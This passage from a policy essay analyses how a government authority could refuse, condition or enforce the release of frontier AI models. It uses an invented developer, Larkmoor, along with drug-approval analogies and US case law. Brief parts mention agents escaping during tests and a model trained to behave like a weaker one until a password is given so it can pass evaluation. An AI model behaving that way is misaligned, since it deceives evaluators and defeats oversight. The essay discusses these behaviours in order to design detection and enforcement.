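The remaining proposals would help officials learn about a danger in time. Companies would have 48 hours to report most critical safety incidents, down from 15 days, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

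None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce new bills until December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin notes that Becerra also welcomed the standards and independent verification but did not mention the cap on AI research.

By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor could instead call a special session, where a simple majority is enough and a law takes effect about three months after the session ends. Supporters may have to choose between a stronger law and an earlier one, because winning two-thirds of the votes could mean giving up the most contested powers.

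Companies would probably challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders and unfairly allows a model to be shut down before a hearing. Congress could also intervene by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would prohibit new state requirements for third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic AI risks. The bill's summary does not list shutdown orders among the prohibited subjects, so California might keep its emergency power but lose the verification system meant to help officials decide when to use it.

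### Should the evaluator also decide?

Larkmoor's evaluator knows better than any official why the model solved 31% of the tasks. If she had the power to refuse the release herself, she could stop it as soon as she found the danger, and no minister could overrule her to please a donor. Sexton sees this as an advantage of letting IVOs govern release. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for giving the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, which delays enforcement and exposes it to politics.

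But knowing whether the model solved 31% does not settle whether Larkmoor may release it. That also depends on how much the model would help vaccine researchers, whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and how much risk the public should accept. An evaluator has no special authority on these matters, and voters cannot remove her.

Giving her the decision could also distort her findings. If a score of 20% or more automatically blocked a $1 billion launch, Larkmoor would put far more pressure on her firm over a doubtful 21% than if someone else weighed her report and decided. She might also start rounding doubtful scores up, because she would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a useful product.

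In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the cause of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot ground aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration can, and its parent, the Department of Transportation, must by law answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The board can be blunt partly because its findings do not shut down anyone's business.

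The FRONTIER Act also separates the body that warns from the official who decides, but it does not clearly require the official to answer. Its summary says an IVO refers an imminent risk to the Secretary "for consideration" and mentions no deadline for a reply. A Secretary who preferred not to upset a large company might do nothing, and the public might never learn of the warning. Requiring a written answer within a few days would leave the decision with an elected government and create a record of it.

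The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. Commerce would have to find grounds for revoking an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the IVO had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This should discourage false clearances. It may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for the Secretary to notice the serious ones.

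Even if the evaluator does not make the decision, she should be able to tell the authority directly what she found. Otherwise the authority will have to rely on the developer's summary of the test, as the decision at Larkmoor relied on the slide with the green box.

### Licensing a model, a use or a company

The law also has to specify what a refusal authority can refuse. Most of the American proposals cover models, which are easy to identify by the fingerprint of their files and which an evaluator can test. But developers change their products constantly, so the law has to define when a licensed model counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

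*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that authorisation should attach to a specific use. The fallacy in the title is to demand that scientists explain a model's inner workings before anyone may deploy it. Patients rely on a surgeon's training, the monitoring of her results and a procedure for revoking her right to operate, without needing a theory of her brain. These safeguards all apply to a defined job.

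Their main evidence is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a complex management problem beyond the model's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A licence covering every use of the model would have allowed its use on that problem, while a ban would have lost the benefit on the other tasks.

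Konrad and colleagues list six conditions for authorising a use.

- It has a defined domain.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the results after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- The people it affects can appeal.
- The authority can withdraw permission under conditions set in advance.

A use scores 1 or 0 on each condition, and its overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital tool that met five conditions but had no monitoring would average 83%, yet it would not get permission because its lowest score would be 0. The rule prevents a developer from making up for a missing safeguard with excellent test results. It is also very strict. The paper cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, of which only 62 (9%) had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release. The rule might have refused the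 other 630 if it had been applied to those documents.

Licensing by use suits hospitals, banks and courts, which apply for permission, keep records and have something to lose. It is much less helpful against catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants Larkmoor's model for a biological weapon will not apply for a licence. Konrad and colleagues answer that when anyone can download a model, the legal duties pass to whoever builds it into an important service. This addresses careless clinics but not criminals. Licensing by use also does not cover agents that escape during a test, before the model has any authorised use.

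A company licence would cover those cases because it can set conditions for security, internal testing and governance. Larkmoor's autumn model solved only 12% of the tasks and would have deserved a model licence, so only a condition on the company could have penalised Larkmoor for starting the rollout before its committee had voted. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would examine a company's framework, governance and monitoring, even though the emergency orders apply to a model.

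But a company licence is hard to withdraw. Revoking Larkmoor's would cut off customers of all its models, including the safe ones, so a regulator would hesitate, much as governments hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm. Aviation uses separate permissions. One certificate covers an aircraft's design and another covers the airline, which also needs approval for particular kinds of operation. For AI, a company licence could cover training and internal use, each frontier model could need its own approval for release, and existing regulators could handle use in medicine or lending. Larkmoor would then have more offices to deal with, but each could credibly threaten to refuse permission because a refusal would affect less of the company's business.

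### The case for leaving the decision with developers

The Trump administration wants faster AI development and cites competition from China. CalMatters reports that Trump described the industry's own calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Hatheway quotes the administration's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and notes that it issued an order against state AI regulation in December 2025. On this view, an outside veto would hold back American developers while their competitors continued.

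Several of the largest developers opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules belonged in federal law. Its support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with that preference for federal law, but also convenient for the company, because the Act would replace many state duties with a single federal system.

There are better reasons to be cautious about an outside veto than a company's convenience. Developers know their models best and can repair or withdraw one within hours. Wrongly refusing a model causes harm that nobody sees, for example if hospitals go without a tool that would have found their security flaws before attackers did. Whoever holds the veto may also misuse it, as many people suspected with Fable 5.

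Developers sometimes refuse to deploy their own models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. A different chief executive, or the same one in a worse financial year, could have released the model.

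The arguments about speed and lost benefits are much stronger against requiring a permit for every release than against an order that needs compelling evidence, expires after 45 days and goes before a judge. A developer that is already containing the danger will rarely receive such an order. Officials could misuse either power for political ends, but the government can already suspend a model through export controls and would keep that power if the law stayed as it is.

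The comparison with China is also weaker than it appears. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a regulator's approval for their public chatbots, and they have kept releasing competitive models. This shows that an AI industry can grow while a government holds the power to refuse deployment. However, the Chinese regulator looks mainly for forbidden content, and a serious test for catastrophic risk might not be as quick.

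## Making a refusal decision and enforcing it

A refusal authority needs a procedure as well as a legal power. Suppose a state has created such an authority, and no developer may release a frontier model without the authority's permission. The state has also made Larkmoor's original rule a standard for all developers: if a model solves more than 20% of the biology tasks, its safeguards must withstand 100 hours of attack by skilled testers. The case below is invented.

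### One case from filing to lifting

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkmoor applies to release a new model |
| 4 | The authority returns the file because logs from two test runs are missing |
| 11 | Larkmoor supplies the logs, and the authority's 60-day time limit starts |
| 41 | The evaluator reports that the model solves 38% of the tasks and that her team broke its safeguards after 22 hours |
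| 48 | Larkmoor answers that it has improved the safeguards since then |
| 58 | Her team breaks the improved safeguards after 41 hours |
| 66 | The authority refuses general release but lets 50 vetted laboratories use the model |
| 80 | Larkmoor appeals to a court |
| 101 | The court upholds the decision |
| 150 | Two teams each fail to break a redesigned safeguard in 100 hours, and the authority lifts the refusal |

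A complete file would contain the model's fingerprint, the uses Larkmoor plans, every test log, the safeguards and a plan for monitoring the model after release. In *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), software checks that all the required evidence is present and unaltered before anyone scores it. If something is missing, the application fails or goes to a person for review.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, would start much earlier, while the model is still in training. The regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and on an experiment to demonstrate each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would repeat a sample without announcing which. Agreeing on the list before anyone knows the results makes it harder for either side to change the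 requirements to fit the results.

Larkmoor's answer on day 48 is legitimate because a developer should be able to correct an evaluator's mistake or fix the problems she found. But the improved safeguards are a new product, so the authority has them tested instead of accepting Larkmoor's description.

The written reasons matter as much as the result, because Larkmoor needs them to fix the problem and a court needs them to review the decision. "The model poses an unacceptable risk" is too vague for either purpose. In a useful decision, the authority would explain that the safeguards failed after 41 hours when the requirement was 100, and that Larkmoor can reapply once a redesign withstands two independent teams. The authority can publish the whole decision except the method of attack.

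On appeal, the judge can review whether the authority followed its procedure, considered Larkmoor's answer and had evidence for its conclusion, without having to decide how dangerous the model is. The refusal stays in force during the appeal, as California's emergency orders would, so the court has to rule within weeks.

The authority asks for two teams because a weak safeguard can survive one team's testing by luck. If testers break a safeguard at random times, once every 50 hours on average, the safeguard has about a 14% chance of lasting 100 hours. A developer that applied five times with equally weak safeguards would have about a 52% chance of passing at least once. If the safeguard had to withstand two independent teams each time, that chance would fall to about 9%. The authority should also count earlier failures and ask what the developer has changed since.

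### If the deadline passes in silence

American drug law has tried both allowing sales unless the regulator objects and requiring its approval first. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took the first approach, and *Certified Safe* notes that it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

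If a model is approved automatically when the authority misses its deadline, the developer benefits from the authority's staff shortages and can overwhelm it with documents just before the deadline. Automatic refusal would let officials block a model without giving reasons. For frontier models, a better rule would keep the model off the market but let the developer ask a court to order a decision within, say, ten days. Approval could safely be automatic for minor updates that the authority has already defined as low-risk.

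### A threshold that nobody can measure

Suppose that refusing a model costs $40 million in delay and prevents a possible $1 billion loss. If p is the chance of that loss, refusal is the cheaper choice when

p × $1 billion > $40 million,

which means when p is more than 4%. The $1 billion figure has a counterpart in law, since CalMatters reports that California's SB 53 counts theft or damage above that amount as catastrophic. For a $100 billion loss, the threshold falls to 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500.

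The threshold also depends on who bears the costs of refusal and on how much harm it really prevents.

| Assumption | Refuse when the chance of the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| $40 million in delay, $1 billion loss | 4% |
| The same delay, $100 billion loss | 0.04% |
| $1 billion loss, but users also lose $200 million in benefits | 24% |
| $1 billion loss, but refusal prevents only half the risk because a rival sells a similar model | 8% |

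The authority has no feasible way to test whether Larkmoor's model is above or below such a threshold. By the calculation used earlier for sampling records, it would need to observe 74 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 4%. For 0.04%, it would need to observe 7,488, which would take 1,872 years at four releases a year.

The authority can instead estimate the probability of each step that leads to a disaster. Someone has to attempt an attack (say 20%), get past the safeguards (50%), receive help that makes the difference (10%) and then succeed (4%). Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.04%. If each could be half or twice as large, the result could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.64%. Attacking the safeguards for 100 hours improves only the second estimate. Even if the authority knew that figure exactly, the range would still be 0.005%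 to 0.32%.

Regulators in some other fields can set very low numerical limits on risk. The FAA allows a commercial space launch only if the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast is at most 0.0001, which engineers can calculate from the rocket's design and route. *Certified Safe* considers it unreasonable to expect similar precision for frontier AI, because researchers have little experience of the harms and do not understand the models well, and both are changing quickly.

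### Who has to prove what

The same evidence therefore leads to different decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Larkmoor can release the model if the authority must prove that the risk is above 0.04%, but not if Larkmoor must prove that the risk is below 0.04%, because neither will be able to prove its case.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers, who hold most of the evidence, can produce more and earn the profit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) likewise makes companies responsible for proving that their systems are trustworthy and perform as claimed. But requiring developers to prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe would amount to a ban.

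A workable law could split the burden of proof. Larkmoor would have to prove it met each requirement on a published list, such as the 100 hours. If it did, the authority could still refuse, but only if it produced evidence of a specific danger the list had missed. Legislators would decide how much risk to accept when they approved the list, before any company's launch depended on it.

The list is also the weakest part of this arrangement. *Certified Safe* calls writing it perhaps the most threatening problem for approval before release, since nobody can name every way a new model could cause harm. Regulators may also prepare only for disasters like those they have already seen.

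The law has to say how sure the authority must be that a model meets each requirement. Suppose another Larkmoor model solves 34 of 200 biology tasks, or 17%, against the limit of 20%. Allowing for chance, its true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 22%. Saparning proposes that in safety-critical uses the pessimistic end of the range must be within the limit, so this model would need the extra safeguards. If it solved 136 of 800 tasks, also 17%, the range would be about 14% to 20%, with the upper end just under the limit. Developers would therefore benefit from running better tests, whereas under a rule based on the 17% alone, both results would lead to the same decision.

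### When a limited release is better

On day 66, the authority could refuse the model, release it to everyone, or release it only to vetted laboratories. Suppose a general release carried a 6% chance of the $1 billion loss, or $60 million in expected harm, and a complete refusal cost $40 million. Limiting the release to 50 vetted laboratories might reduce the chance of the loss to 0.5%, or $5 million in expected harm, and the cost of delay to $15 million. Limited release would then be the best option, with a total expected cost of $20 million.

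A limited release works when the danger comes mainly from unknown users and the people who benefit most are easy to identify. It works badly if the model itself might break into other computers, because the model could do so even when the customer is trustworthy. A limited release also should not include the model's weights, since one careless laboratory could leak them to everyone.

Saparning calls this outcome "approved with conditions" and would put the conditions and an expiry date into a digitally signed certificate, which the authority could revoke after a serious incident. The expiry date is important. Drug regulators often approve a medicine early if the company agrees to complete further studies, but *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* finds it unclear how far the FDA can ensure that companies finish on time. If Larkmoor's permission ended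 after 90 days unless it supplied the promised monitoring data, Larkmoor rather than the authority would be under pressure to act before the deadline.

### What drug approval shows about both errors

Drug regulators have made enough decisions for researchers to count some of their mistakes. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 4.2% of the new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later came off the market, and cites an American figure of 2.9% (16 of 548). Many more drugs stay on sale with new restrictions or warnings. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how treatments move from animal studies to patients, reports that about a third of the novel therapeutics approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most commonly a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest.

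Later warnings show that a long and expensive approval process still leaves much to discover. Only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. A later warning does not prove that the approval was a false clearance, because a useful drug can have a rare side effect that no trial of reasonable size would find.

Faster approval may increase this error. The same review cites a finding that drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. But those routes serve patients with serious diseases, who often take riskier drugs. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, found in a simple comparison that those with a priority review had more serious safety problems. When the researchers considered all the approval factors together, they reported long-term use and a boxed warning at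 approval as the independent predictors. Speed alone may therefore explain less than the simple comparison suggests.

False refusals are much harder to count, because nobody records which patients an unapproved drug would have saved. The conventional standard gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates, for each disease, the limit that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from false approvals and false refusals.

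In the working paper of the same name, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on deaths and disability to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. Wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as wrongly approving one. For prostate cancer, wrong approval is slightly worse. They assumed that a drug was as likely to work as not, and also counted the harm to trial participants given a bad drug and to other patients kept waiting for a good one.

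In the published version, the best standard for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. The same agency can therefore be too cautious about one product and too permissive about another.

An AI authority could apply this reasoning by being stricter about a model that can help design viruses than about one that only writes advertisements, but it could not copy the percentages. The people who take a risky cancer drug are mostly the people it might save, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. A bad drug harms patients one at a time and its maker can withdraw it, but a single attack could do all its damage before anyone reacts. Drug regulators can also draw on trials with thousands of patients and a century of records. And unlike a cancer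 treatment, an AI safeguard faces attackers who deliberately look for ways round it.

Applicants' incentives differ too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies approval when companies decide whether applying is worth the risk, and uses $200 million as the cost of a large drug trial. At that cost, a company with a useless drug and a 2.5% chance of approval breaks even only if approval is worth $8 billion. The analysis suggests that the FDA might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs, whose makers have less reason to gamble. AI tests are far cheaper. If an evaluation cost $1 million and a dangerous model had a 30% chance of passing, applying would be profitable on average whenever the launch was worth more than about $3.3 million. An AI authority therefore needs penalties for false applications and a waiting period before a company that fails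 can reapply.

### Ways round a refusal

A company that cannot sell its model still has the model. The ways to get value from it call for different rules.

| Way round the refusal | What would close it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep using the model inside the company | A licence that covers training and internal use, with records of what runs on the company's computers | A small hidden copy |
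| The developer publishes the weights | A separate permission for publishing, and strong security from the start of training | Nobody can recall a published copy |
| The company moves abroad | Rules that apply to any service offered to local customers | Activity that takes place entirely abroad |
| It makes many small updates without refiling | Comparison with the last version the authority examined | Deciding which changes are large enough |
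| It gives the model a new name or purpose | Rules based on capabilities and file fingerprints | A substitute that behaves differently in tests |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that licensing only deployment may be inadequate because thieves or insiders can release a model before the developer deploys it. A development licence could require the developer to protect against theft and to assess risks before each new training run.

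Moving abroad takes time. Wiblin argues that a company could not move all its researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can, with some limits, apply to companies that do business there. Given several years, Larkmoor could still train its next model elsewhere, so this protection weakens with time.

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a carelessly written refiling rule. Suppose the authority cleared a model that solved 12% of the biology tasks, and Larkmoor must refile only if an update raises the score by more than three percentage points. Five updates that each add two points would take the model to 22%, above the limit, without a new application. If every update were compared with the cleared version, Larkmoor would have to refile at the second update, when the score reached 16%.

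Model substitution is the hardest kind of evasion to detect. A developer could submit a safe model for evaluation and give customers a different one, or train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* lists checks on computing hardware and training data as possible remedies, but in 2024 it included unapproved deployment among the problems that needed much more research.

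### Objections to an outside refusal

Even a well-designed procedure will delay some good products. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years, according to an article that Sexton cites. Commenters warned NTIA that licensing could delay corrections to products already on sale, which would make people less safe. An authority should therefore let developers install urgent safety fixes immediately and report them afterwards. It can shorten other reviews by checking each test result as soon as the developer has it, as *Certified Safe* suggests, though a novel danger will sometimes take months to investigate.

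Companies may also capture the authority, so that its officials serve the industry they regulate. Developers employ most of the experts, and officials may hope to work for them later. The appeals procedure can make this worse, because a developer will appeal every costly refusal while nobody appeals a mistaken clearance. Letting a public advocate challenge clearances would partly offset this pressure. The advocate would need access to the evaluator's full report and money for experts.

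Political misuse needs a different remedy. After Fable 5 was suspended, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated a competitor the same way. A rule could require the authority to explain, whenever it refuses a model, why similar models remain on sale. A determined government could still invent a reason, but a court could compare that reason with the authority's treatment of the similar models.

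A licence may protect large companies from new competitors, who can't afford lawyers and months without revenue. One commenter told NTIA that licensing would create a "regulatory moat". *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem if the law covers only the most expensive models, since their developers already spend over $100 million on training. The threshold for coverage would have to change as training became cheaper, and eventually the law might reach small firms or miss dangerous models.

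Foreign competition weakens the case for refusal most when local customers can use a foreign model instead. The authority can apply the same rules to foreign services, but it can't stop people from downloading weights. If half the harm would happen even after a refusal, the threshold for refusal doubles, as in the earlier table. This is a reason to refuse less often, but only a weak reason to stop refusing models that are clearly more dangerous than anything a rival offers.

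### Legal challenges in the United States

Developers could argue that a model's code, weights or answers are speech, and that the government may not require a permit to speak. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly. If judges treated releasing a model like showing a film, the state could not make Larkmoor prove that its model was safe.

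The state would answer that it is regulating what the model does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld limits on code that unlocked copy-protected films, because of what the code did when someone ran it. Rules about models helping with weapons and hacking fit that reasoning better than rules about misinformation. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend than a ban on selling a service, since publication looks more like speech.

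A developer could also claim that one state was regulating the whole country. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The decision helps a state that blocks a model's sale to its own residents, but it gives less support to a state that orders a data centre in another state to stop training.

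Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, except in emergencies. The Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous surface mining in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), partly because mine operators could get a prompt review afterwards. An emergency shutdown order has the best chance of surviving if the law defines the emergency narrowly and guarantees a hearing within days. An ordinary refusal is easier to defend because Larkmoor can answer the evidence before the decision.

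### Checking that the model is really off

Larkmoor's statement that it has complied with a refusal is another self-declaration. The authority can check it by comparing the refused model's fingerprint with the files on the computers that serve customers. It can also test the public service. Suppose Larkmoor's older model solves 12% of a set of harmless but difficult tasks and the refused one solves 38%. Inspectors can submit 100 of these tasks through ordinary accounts. The older model would rarely solve more than about 20, so a score near 38 would be strong evidence that Larkmoor was serving the refused model.

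The inspectors should not identify themselves, because Larkmoor could send known inspectors to the older model. Volkswagen did something similar when it put software into 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving.

Neither method reveals secret use inside the company. To detect it, the authority can compare the company's computing capacity with the work it reports. If Larkmoor has 100,000 chips and its records account for 70,000, it should have to explain how it uses the other 30,000. Inspectors can then examine a random sample of jobs and visit the data centre unannounced. These checks are good at finding a model that serves thousands of employees. They are less likely to catch a few engineers running a copy on far fewer chips, and no inspection can prove that no copy exists.

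The authority can also get evidence from a company's staff. In August 2015, after Volkswagen had given regulators false explanations, an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators about the software. The law could protect employees who report a breach of a refusal and pay them a share of the fine. *Certified Safe* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

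*Certified Safe* also expects most developers to obey a refusal because they will soon need approval for another model. That incentive is strong while each model is out of date within a year, but it weakens if one becomes so valuable for internal research that the company no longer cares about its next application. The authority should therefore inspect most closely when a refused model could help build its successor.
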